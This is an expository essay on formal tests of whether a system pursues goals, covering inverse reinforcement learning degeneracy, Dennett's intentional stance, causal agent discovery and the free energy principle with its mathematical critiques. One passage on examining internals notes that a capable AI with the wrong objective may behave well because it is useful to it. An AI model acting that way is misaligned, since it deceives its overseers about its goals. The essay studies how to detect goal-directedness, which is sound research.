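# Free-energy, causal and maximum-entropy tests of agency

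## What a test for goal pursuit must rule out

A formal test of agency is a mathematical criterion for deciding whether a system pursues a goal, or how strongly it does so. Researchers in different fields have developed different tests. The free energy principle, from theoretical neuroscience, starts from a persistent statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. Causal agent discovery looks for systems that would adapt if their actions had different consequences. Measures built on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, start from how well a goal predicts what a system does. Much of the current interest comes from machine learning, where engineers can train a neural network to do well at a task without knowing whether the trained network pursues that task, something else that coincided with it during training, or nothing.

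All of these tests have to cope with one awkward fact: whatever a system does, there is some goal that fits.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

The fact is easiest to see in a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a table of probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the present state and the action taken. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule, possibly random, that maps what the system observes to what it does. A utility function ranks outcomes by number; in reinforcement learning it goes by the name of reward function, $r$, and attaches a number to each step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy by its expected return,

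$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, but a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest example is a constant reward function. If every step earns the same reward, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal.

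Excluding constant reward functions is not enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a two-line proof that any policy is optimal for some reward function that discriminates between actions. The function gives 0 for any action the policy would take in the current state and −1 for any other. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in states it never reaches.

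Suppose a world has two rooms, $\gamma = 0.5$, and the reward is 0 for switching rooms and −1 for staying. A policy of always switching has a return of 0, compared with −1 for choosing by coin flip and −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = −2 for always staying, so always switching is the unique optimum. If the two rewards are swapped, always staying is the unique optimum by the same margin.

Such a goal only restates the behaviour in the language of goals. Every possible behaviour has one, so we learn nothing about the system by finding it.

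Requiring perfect optimality would, if anything, make the problem worse. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that no real-world agent is exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward function. A test that accepts only exact fits would therefore reject a plausible goal that the system pursues with occasional mistakes, and accept a contrived one that fits its behaviour exactly.

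Allowing for mistakes doesn't remove the problem either. A common way to do it is to add a bonus for randomness to the return, with a weight $\lambda$, so that the best policy favours good actions but sometimes takes poor ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions $f$ then produce a given policy. Choose any function $v$ of the states whatever, and

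$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

will do, where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v(s)$ turns out to be the value of being in state $s$. The slack is easy to count. With $n$ states and $k$ actions a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of them, since its probabilities in each state must add up to one, and $n$ remain free. In the two-room world the policy supplies two numbers and the reward function needs four.

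### The lectern, the stone and the go-playing network

The philosopher Daniel Dennett faced the same difficulty in *True Believers* (1981), which compares strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, which the formal work mostly leaves aside, one predicts that an alarm clock will ring because clocks are built to. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

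A test for goal pursuit must rule out objects like the lectern in a lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett answers that the intentional stance tells us nothing new in this case, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that we had no other practical way to get.

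Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a comparison between two descriptions of one system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal, while an agent description names a function that the system optimises. They use three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, which saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, plays at a high level even without the search procedure it is normally paired with. Its device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its agent description, "it wants to win at go", takes one line.

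One worry is that the verdict depends on who is predicting. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with the sharpest version of this objection. Martians who could compute our every movement from particle physics would not need the intentional stance, which suggests that we would not be believers from their point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through countless combinations of finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of what the broker wants identifies what those combinations have in common. I think most readers will accept that this pattern is real.

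Systems like the thermostat are harder to classify, because rival descriptions work about equally well and the choice of description language can decide the result. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their method's probability of agency as subjective.

Systems like AlphaGo's network matter most for what follows. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its behaviour scores well. Freezing the network stops this adjustment, so a frozen policy may still respond to new inputs, but its rule for responding no longer changes.

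### Probability and cause

The tests share a few concepts, including conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not help predict the other. For example, the readings of two thermometers in a room rise and fall together, but if the room's temperature is already known and the thermometers' errors are unrelated, one reading does not help predict the other.

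The rest of this section uses an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement, and from both to whether the mouse eats.

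An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, and leaves the other causal links unchanged. Seeing the mouse go right raises the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.5 to 0.8, but pushing the mouse to the right leaves that probability at 0.5. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value, for instance by making cheese on the left more common.

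Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution $p$ is: $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$. Cross-entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$, is the average penalty for predicting with $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, the extra penalty for predicting with $q$ instead of $p$, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms, the mouse's choice has an entropy of 0.50. If an observer assigns probability 1/2 to each option, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.19.

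### What a test can look at

Some criteria use long-run statistics about which states a system keeps returning to and which variables are independent of each other. Researchers can collect these statistics without intervening on the system, but a stone has them too, so having them does not show that a system pursues goals.

Comparing a goal's predictions with chance is a stricter test. The 0.19 above is how much better we can predict the mouse by knowing its habits than by guessing, and if a goal provides this advantage, there is some reason to think it is more than a label for the behaviour. The strength of that reason depends on which goals are permitted, because "do what I do" would predict any deterministic policy perfectly.

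Changing the environment can show that a proposed goal is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but face sufficiently different transition probabilities, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. If a policy treats every state exactly as before when the environment changes, $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ fits both environments (with $v$ set to zero in the formula above), and by the theorem it is the only reward function that does, up to an added constant. This is the "do what I do" reward function again, with the policy's own probabilities as the scores. A second environment therefore helps to identify a goal only if the behaviour changes with it, either because the policy is retrained or because it can observe the difference.

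Finally, a test can examine a system's internals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives a philosophical reason to do this. Two systems can behave identically while only one has the capacity in question, and language models in particular learn to imitate people who have goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a practical reason. A capable system with the wrong objective may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it, so task success becomes weaker evidence of its objective as capabilities grow.

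Dennett would dispute the first of these reasons. He holds that being a believer consists entirely in being reliably predictable, although he adds that versatile behaviour severely limits what a system's internals can be like. The disagreement matters less in practice, because nobody observes a network's behaviour on every possible input. Two networks that agree on all the inputs tried so far may differ on the next, and their internal states may indicate this in advance.

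### Four demands

These difficulties suggest four demands to make of any criterion.

1. Some systems must fail it. The lectern is the warning here, and so is the reward function that makes any policy optimal. MacDermott and colleagues keep that function out by scoring goals over variables other than the system's own actions; another option is to favour simple reward functions, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* does.

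2. It must separate accidental from directed success. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Good results alone cannot settle the matter.

3. It must identify the goal. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism, wired to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Give it more senses and more ways to act, and fewer interpretations fit. Perfect precision is too much to ask, since some differences between reward functions, such as scale, never alter the optimal policy. Others, as Gleave and Toyer note, do alter it, but perhaps only in states that no one has yet observed. A criterion that leaves those open cannot tell us what the system will do somewhere new.

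4. It must be applicable to a frozen network. People deploy networks whose parameters have stopped changing, and want to know about the network itself as well as the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as an agent and the frozen policy as none, because the policy does not adapt when its actions come to have different effects. A test that waits for adaptation can still reach a frozen network where the change shows up in its inputs. Where it doesn't, the network will carry on as before, whether or not it was pursuing anything.

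## The free-energy view of agency

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle as an account of the brain, and he and his co-authors have since extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start with a thing that exists and try to work out what it must be doing, whereas many theories in biology try to say what things must do in order to exist. They conclude that it will look as if it were inferring the causes of what happens at its boundary and acting to stay in its usual states. Much of the argument is ordinary statistical physics, and it helps to notice where words like "belief" and "preference" are introduced.

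### Persistence as a flow towards likely states

The argument starts from a system whose state $x$ (a list of numbers, such as positions, temperatures or voltages) changes partly by rule and partly by chance:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

The flow $f(x)$ is the average rate of change in state $x$, and $\omega$ is random noise with covariance $2\Gamma$, so $\Gamma$ measures the noise's strength. Friston and colleagues choose this equation, the Langevin equation, because physicists can derive statistical, classical and quantum mechanics from it.

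They then assume that the system persists. Noise alone would scatter it over more and more states. If it instead keeps returning to a limited range of states, it has a steady-state density $p(x)$, a probability distribution over states that does not change over time. The surprisal of a state is $I(x) = -\ln p(x)$, which is low for states the system often occupies and high for those it rarely visits.

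A steady state puts a constraint on the flow. Noise keeps spreading probability outwards from wherever it is concentrated, so the flow has to bring it back at the same rate. This gives

$$f(x) = -\Gamma\,\nabla I(x) + Q\,\nabla I(x),$$

where $\nabla I$ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. (A correction term joins these two if $Q$ varies from state to state.) The term with $\Gamma$ runs downhill, towards likelier states. The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric, which means that it turns the gradient through a right angle, so its term carries the system around among states of equal surprisal and leaves the density alone. Friston and colleagues compare this circulation to stirring coffee, which helps the sugar to spread.

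Suppose an animal's temperature varies around 37 °C with a variance of 0.25, and $\Gamma$ is 0.1 when we measure time in hours. The surprisal is then $2(x-37)^2$ plus a constant, its slope is $4(x-37)$, and the flow is $-0.4(x-37)$. At 38 °C the animal cools, on average, by 0.4 degrees an hour. This calculation uses no information about the animal's brain or the temperature it needs to survive, and an equation of the same form describes a bead on a spring in warm water.

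### The boundary between a thing and its surroundings

To separate a thing from everything else, Friston and colleagues divide the system's states into four groups: external states $\eta$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $\mu$. In their example of a single cell, the internal states are those inside the cell, the sensory states are those of its surface, and the active states are those of the protein filaments beneath the surface that move it. The groups influence each other only in certain ways:

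$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta, & \dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s,\\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a, & \dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu.
\end{aligned}$$

External states do not directly affect internal or active states, and internal states do not directly affect external or sensory states. Friston and colleagues call this a "particular partition" because it picks out a "particle", their word for any thing, whether a molecule or a person.

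The sensory and active states together make up the boundary, $b = (s, a)$, and the boundary has to be a Markov blanket:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\,p(\mu \mid b).$$

In words, inside and outside are conditionally independent given the boundary. The four equations imply this independence if, among other conditions, the circulating part of the flow does not couple the two sides.

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a small example with one external, one blanket and one internal variable, in that order, which jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero. They specify it by its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

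$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Pi^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & -0.5 & 0.25\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ 0.25 & -0.5 & 0.75\end{bmatrix}.$$

The zeros in the corners of $\Pi$ express the blanket condition. The inside and outside variables are correlated, with a covariance of 0.25 and a correlation of one third, but the correlation vanishes once we fix the blanket variable.

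### How the inside comes to carry a belief

The rest of the argument builds on that leftover correlation. In the three-variable example, if the blanket variable has the value $b$, the expected external and internal states are both $-b/2$. Anyone who knows the expected internal state therefore also knows the expected external state, even though the two states never interact directly. They are correlated because each is correlated with the blanket variable.

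Da Costa and colleagues call the function from the expected internal state to the expected external state a synchronisation map. They prove that it exists exactly when any two blanket states that lead to the same expected internal state also lead to the same expected external state. For example, the map can still exist if different patterns of light on the retina produce the same activity in the visual cortex, as long as those patterns all come from the same expected scene. In the Gaussian case with random couplings, the map exists with probability 1 if there are at least as many internal dimensions as blanket dimensions. It does not exist if the expected external state varies with the blanket state but the expected internal state does not. A blanket is therefore necessary for what follows but not sufficient, as *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*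 (2026) also points out.

Where the map exists, Friston and colleagues attach a probability distribution over external states to each most likely internal state:

$$q_\mu(\eta) = p(\eta \mid b).$$

They call $q_\mu$ a belief, used here as a technical term for a probability distribution. An internal state "encodes" a belief in the sense that one can use the state's value to look up the distribution. In the example, an expected internal state of 0.3 corresponds to the belief that the external state is about 0.3, with a variance of 0.5.

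Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they stipulate this definition rather than derive it from a representation found inside the system. They also note that the set-up is symmetric, so we could swap the labels and just as well say that the environment tracks the organism.

### Free energy and what "preference" means

Variational free energy comes from statistics, where it measures how well an approximate belief accounts for some data. For a particle it is

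$$F(s,a,\mu) = D\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s,a,\mu)\big] + I(s,a,\mu),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. It equals surprisal when the belief is exactly right.

Friston and colleagues define the belief so that it is exactly right for the most likely internal states. The divergence is then zero, so free energy equals surprisal and $F$ can replace $I$ in the equations for the flow. The most likely internal and active states therefore move down the gradient of free energy, apart from the circulating part of the flow. In the usual interpretation, given in *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), changes in internal states are a form of perception because they can reduce only the divergence, and changes in active states are a form of action because they can reduce only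 the surprisal.

When statisticians minimise free energy, they do so entirely by reducing the divergence, adjusting the belief until it fits the data. In the derivation above, the divergence is zero throughout, so Friston and colleagues ask whether talk of inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They reply that if a system is described by its velocity, acceleration and so on as well as its position, its most likely internal states follow the same equations as a Bayesian filter, at least over short stretches of time. A Bayesian filter is a standard inference method that engineers use to track a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. I find this a better argument than the stipulation, though a thing can follow such equations without having been built or selected to track anything.

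If active states tend to lower surprisal, they tend to return the system to the states it usually occupies. An observer will see the system return after a disturbance, so its action looks like keeping to preferred states. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, describes the steady state as defining the system's range of preferred states in this sense.

"Preference" here means only the states that the system tends to occupy. The utility function is $\ln p(x)$, which we obtain by recording where the system spends its time. An insomniac who lies awake most nights therefore has a preference for lying awake. A defender can soften this by taking the density from the kind of creature instead of the individual. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* treats the likely states as those typical of an organism's phenotype. Since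 humans generally sleep at night, the insomniac would then have a preference for sleeping. But someone has to decide which kind the individual belongs to, and the equations don't determine that.

This utility function resembles the "do what I do" reward function, except that it scores states instead of actions. A system can therefore be outside its preferred states for a while and act to return to them, so "preference" means a little more here than a list of the system's own actions.

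This scheme also merges preferences and beliefs, which Dennett's intentional stance keeps separate. Friston and colleagues show this with a simulated arm that appears to write by hand. Its internal model represents a series of points that attract the finger one after another, but no such points exist, and the arm itself obeys ordinary mechanics. The model predicts the sensations the arm would have if the points existed, and the active states apply forces that reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations, so the arm traces something like a row of letters. The false belief functions as a desire because action makes its predictions come true.

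### From states to paths

Assuming a steady state is a strong assumption for living things, because they grow, age and die. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops it and works with the probabilities of whole paths, which are the system's trajectories over some period. A path also has a surprisal, which depends on how much noise it would take to push the system along that path. The most likely path is the one the system would follow without noise.

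This version makes the blanket easier to justify. In the four equations for the partition, no part of the flow depends on both internal and external states. If the noise sources are also independent, then internal and external paths are independent given the boundary's path, and this can be shown without first solving for a steady state. Da Costa now regards this as the proper way to define a boundary. The claim that a blanket over paths also implies a blanket over states is still a conjecture for large non-linear systems in general, with only partial proofs.

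The belief is now a distribution over external paths, encoded by the most likely internal path, as long as different boundary paths produce different internal ones. Friston and colleagues require only that the flow stays fixed over the period described, and they treat learning, which changes the flow slowly, separately. This description doesn't require the system to adapt its parameters, so a frozen policy doesn't rule it out.

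They then distinguish active particles, which have active states, from inert particles, which have none. An inert particle's internal states may still follow the equations of a Bayesian filter, but they cannot affect anything outside the particle, so no observer could find out. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They think this blocks panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because claims about inference can only concern particles that act.

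Even for active particles, Friston and colleagues say only that a particle *looks as if* it were inferring something. They argue that observers see the boundary and have to guess what lies behind it. This caution is reasonable for animals, but it has less force for an artificial neural network, since engineers can record everything that happens inside one.

Random fluctuations also affect the sensory, active and internal states of a dissipative particle, but are negligible for a conservative particle, in the physicist's sense of the word. Large things tend to be conservative because their fluctuations average out. For example, a population of thousands of neurons responds in much the same way each time, even though each neuron is noisy. Friston and colleagues say that all macroscopic particles are arguably conservative. If so, the condition excludes little at the scale of animals and machines.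 A frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input has no internal noise.

For a conservative particle, the sensory path fully determines what its internal and active states do. Its active states then also follow the gradient of free energy, so the particle resembles a thermostat or a noise-cancelling system. The symmetry between organism and environment also breaks, because only the environment is still noisy.

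### Expected free energy

Systems that plan seem to do more than correct errors as they arise. Friston and colleagues deal with planning through expected free energy, which scores a course of action $\alpha$ (strictly, a joint path of active and internal states):

$$\mathrm{EFE}(\alpha) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(s\mid\alpha)}\big[-\ln p(s)\big]}_{\text{expected cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(s\mid\alpha)}\Big[D\big[p(\eta \mid s,\alpha)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid\alpha)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

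The expected cost, which is the goal-seeking term, is the average surprisal of the sensations that a course of action would bring. It is low when those sensations are typical of the particle. The expected information gain is how much those sensations would, on average, change the particle's beliefs about the outside world. The formula subtracts this gain, so a course of action scores low when it is informative and brings typical sensations.

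Suppose a mouse can sniff or doze. If it sniffs, it smells cheese on the left or on the right with equal probability, and so learns where the cheese is. If it dozes, it smells nothing. Over a long period, it smells cheese on the left 30% of the time, cheese on the right 30% of the time and nothing 40% of the time. Sniffing has an expected surprisal of $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ and an information gain of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so its expected free energy is 0.51. Dozing has an expected surprisal of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ and no information gain, so its expected free energy is 0.92. Sniffing has the lower expected free energy because it reveals where the cheese is, even though smelling nothing is the most "preferred" sensation.

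The scores are also $-\ln 0.6$ and $-\ln 0.4$, the surprisals of sniffing and dozing, which the mouse does 60% and 40% of the time. Friston and colleagues prove that, for a conservative particle, the expected free energy of a course of action equals its surprisal. The course of action with the lowest expected free energy is therefore the most likely one by definition, and saying that the mouse prefers information is another way of stating how often it sniffs.

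Engineers instead start by choosing the preferred sensations and a model of the world, then compute the expected free energy of each plan and let the system act on the result. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{EFE}}$, a rule closely related to the softmax policies of reinforcement learning. Used this way, the formula makes real predictions, because the preferences are not inferred from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

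Friston and colleagues describe a simulation that shows the effect of the information-seeking term. An artificial observer has to decide whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated, and it can see only a small part of the image at a time. It has no preferences about what it sees, so only information guides where it looks. Over eight eye movements, it looks at the places that best distinguish the three hypotheses and becomes more confident in the right one. Like people, it avoids returning to places it has just looked at.

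Familiar theories of choice are special cases of this formula. Without the information gain, expected free energy reduces to expected cost, which is the negative of expected utility in economics and reinforcement learning. Without preferences, only the information gain remains, which statisticians use to design experiments. Expected free energy is also the sum of risk, which is how far the expected sensations diverge from the typical ones, and ambiguity, which is how poorly sensations would reveal their causes. For a conservative particle the ambiguity is already at its minimum, but modellers usually keep the term so that simulated agents avoid places such as dark rooms, where the senses provide little information.

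### Strange particles

Expected free energy describes how a conservative particle behaves, but so far the particle's beliefs are only about the outside world. Friston and colleagues come closest to agency with "strange particles", conservative particles whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. The flow of their internal states is therefore $f_\mu(s,\mu)$, whereas in an ordinary particle it also depends on $a$.

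The inside of a strange particle can learn about its own actions only through its senses, in the same way that it learns about the weather. Its belief therefore has to cover actions as well as external states:

$$q_\mu(\eta, a) = p(\eta, a \mid s).$$

A strange particle's internal states minimise a correspondingly wider free energy, in which courses of action with low expected free energy start out more probable. The particle behaves as if it expected itself to act sensibly, inferred from its sensations what it must be doing, and then moved to confirm that inference. Friston and colleagues therefore say that strange particles have an apparent agency.

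They illustrate this with a fish. To an onlooker, the fish searches for food. From the fish's own point of view, as they describe it, the water happens to carry it along in a way that brings food to its mouth. The fish acts, and has beliefs about its movements, without any belief that it produces them.

It is odd that agency should depend on a missing connection. A robot controller that receives camera images but no direct signal of its motor commands could be strange in this sense, and it would become ordinary if an engineer wired those commands straight into its internal state. Few people would say that this change made the robot less of an agent. Friston and colleagues do have a point, because a system that has to infer its own actions needs a model that includes them, and many simpler systems have no such model.

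### Metacognitive particles and the strength of agency

*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) distinguishes the presence of agency from the sense of agency. Agency is present whenever a particle has active paths that depend on its internal paths, as the fish does. A sense of agency, which the fish lacks, requires the particle to have a belief about that dependence. A strange particle has beliefs about external and active paths but none about its own internal paths, so it can't have a sense of agency.

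Sandved-Smith and Da Costa therefore consider particles with beliefs about their own beliefs. The internal states include a lower level, $\mu^{(1)}$, which encodes beliefs about the world, and a higher level, $\mu^{(2)}$, which encodes beliefs about the lower level. In the passive form, the higher level gets information about the lower level only through the outer boundary and can't act on it through active states of its own. One of their examples is a person who notices with surprise that they can no longer taste coffee. In the active form, a second Markov blanket separates the two levels, forming a particle within the particle, with its own sensory and active states. The inner particle can then adjust the outer one's beliefs, for instance by changing how precise they are, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa liken to directing attention.

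The higher level can now hold a joint belief $Q(\mu^{(1)}, a^{(1)})$ about the lower-level internal path and the action. The strength of agency is the mutual information between the two under that belief:

$$D\big[\,Q(\mu^{(1)}, a^{(1)})\,\|\,Q(\mu^{(1)})\,Q(a^{(1)})\,\big].$$

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a particle might have two possible internal paths and two possible actions, and believe that the two paths are equally likely and so are the two actions. The strength of agency is zero if it believes the action and the internal path are unrelated, 0.37 if it believes they match 90% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it believes they always match.

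This measures how much control the particle believes it has. A gambler who believes he influences the dice could score highly while influencing nothing, and a well-designed controller with no beliefs about itself gets no score. Mutual information is also symmetric, so a high value does not show whether the internal path produces the action or the action produces the internal path. Measuring believed control may be acceptable in an account of the *sense* of agency, since people are sometimes mistaken about how much control they have.

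Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose testing it with the squares task, in which participants move about to find out which of several squares on a screen they control. The two researchers predict that the measure will correlate with how participants behave as they work this out. They also conjecture that every such particle has an innermost level that no further level represents, because each added layer of belief makes the model more complex and must improve its predictions enough to justify that complexity.

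### A description of everything that persists

Kirchhoff and colleagues write that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary or sophisticated "agent" that optimises the evidence for its own existence. They accept that this includes coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous, and recognise the risk that such a broad notion explains nothing.

Friston and colleagues defend the principle's breadth by comparing it to the principle of least action in physics. They say it is a mathematical description of things defined in a certain way, so observation cannot refute it, though observation can refute a specific model built with it, such as a particular account of how an animal moves its eyes. They also cite the complete class theorem, by which, for any combination of behaviour and preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. The theorem is closely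 related to the result that every policy is optimal for some reward function, and they treat it as a feature of the framework. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a rival theory of agency based on how organisms maintain themselves, keeps Markov blankets as useful redescriptions but denies that they make something an agent.

Proponents of the free-energy view look for agency in differences of degree and kind among the systems it describes. Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish mere active inference, which the pendulums perform, from adaptive active inference, in which a system can change how its senses and actions connect it to its environment, and they regard only adaptive systems as autonomous. Friston and colleagues use "sentience" to mean behaviour that rests on inference. They attribute a weak and almost trivial form of it to a thermostat, because a thermostat has only one way to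 act on and represent its surroundings. Organisms differ in how far ahead their likely paths extend, from a cell that drifts up a chemical gradient to an animal that explores out of curiosity. Strange particles lie further along the same scale, and metacognitive particles further still.

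## Whether the free-energy criterion excludes anything

Critics make two objections to the free energy principle. The first is that it is false, either because the mathematics fails or because real systems do not meet its conditions. The second is that it applies to so much that calling something an agent because it satisfies the principle rules nothing out. These objections conflict, because a principle whose conditions almost nothing meets can hardly apply to too much. But several replies to the first objection make the conditions easier to meet, which strengthens the second.

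### Gaps in the original proof

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) is the most detailed attack on the mathematics, and its main target is Friston's 2013 formulation. Biehl and colleagues point out that work on the principle has used "Markov blanket" for two properties. The first is that the inside and outside of a system do not act on each other directly. The second is that, at steady state, the inside and outside are statistically independent once we know the boundary's present state. Biehl and colleagues prove that a system can have either property without the other.

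One of their counterexamples has a single external, sensory, active and internal variable, in that order, with noise of equal strength on each. The flow is $f(x) = Mx$, with

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac23 & 0\\ -\tfrac23 & -1 & -\tfrac23 & 0\\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & -1 & -\tfrac23\\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac23 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each row lists the influences on one variable, and the zeros are exactly those that the partition's four flow equations require. A Markov blanket requires the corner entry of the precision matrix to be zero, but it is −0.14, so inside and outside still have a correlation of 0.15 when the boundary is fixed.

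The circulating part of the flow is responsible. In terms of the noise strength $\Gamma$, the circulation $Q$ and the precision matrix $\Pi$, the flow matrix is $M = (Q - \Gamma)\Pi$. A zero in its corner therefore requires only that

$$\Gamma\,\Pi_{\eta\mu} = (Q\Pi)_{\eta\mu},$$

and both sides can be −0.14, as they are here. Intuitively, fixing the boundary's present state leaves its recent past open, and inside and outside both carry traces of that past. Cancellation can also work the other way. Biehl and colleagues found a system whose inside and outside act on each other weakly, but which has a statistical blanket because the circulation offsets the direct influence.

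In the 2013 version, the internal state at each moment encodes a belief about the outside. Biehl and colleagues also show that a suitable belief need not exist, and that where one does, it can be arbitrarily wrong. The original proof established that the divergence between the belief and the truth does not change as internal and active states change, and wrongly concluded from this that it must be zero. A belief about temperature that is always exactly 40 degrees too high, and otherwise perfect, has a constant but nonzero divergence from the truth.

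In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept much of this criticism. They agree that neither property implies the other, and say that early formulations failed to state that the principle applies only where both hold. They then describe conditions under which both do hold. Circulation may link active states with internal ones, and sensory states with external ones, but it may not cross between these two pairs, and some further independence conditions must be met. They respond to the objection about wrong beliefs by arguing that the system's motion depends only on the slope of the free energy, so a constant error does not affect it, though they add that nothing guarantees the error is constant.

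This reply preserves the equations of motion but weakens the meaning of "belief", since an error of 40 degrees matters to anyone who wants to find out what a system believes. Friston and his co-authors acknowledge that the remaining claim is modest, writing that settling into a steady state "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that these counterexamples do not apply to the later version of the principle, which attaches the belief to the most likely internal state given the boundary. They object instead that this state is a function of the boundary, so it is unclear why we should credit the inside with the belief. In the three-variable Gaussian example from the previous section, the outside has a variance of 0.5 given the boundary, but 0.67 given only the inside. Friston and colleagues answer that the inference appears only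 on average, and that neuroscientists likewise average many recordings to find a brain's response to a stimulus.

The counterexamples refute the 2013 argument but not its successor, which depends on more conditions. They do not affect engineers who build a system to minimise expected free energy, because those engineers assume an agent from the start.

### How often the conditions hold

Biehl and colleagues took their example from a family of four-variable systems. Varying one coupling in these systems while holding the rest fixed gives a blanket at only a few isolated values of that coupling. Aguilera and colleagues studied the question more generally in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022). According to John Pearson's summary in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, they found that weakly coupled linear systems do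 not generally have blankets and need sparse coupling to have them, meaning that each variable acts directly on only some of the others. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) makes a similar case using two standard models of systems that, like living things, are out of equilibrium.

Heins and Da Costa replied to Aguilera and colleagues with an analysis of how sparse coupling relates to blankets. Sparseness can help because of the term $(Q\Pi)_{\eta\mu}$ in the equation above, which adds up contributions from variables that both circulate with the outside and have a direct statistical dependence on the inside. If no variable does both, the sum is zero and the blanket holds. This happens more often in systems with fewer links.

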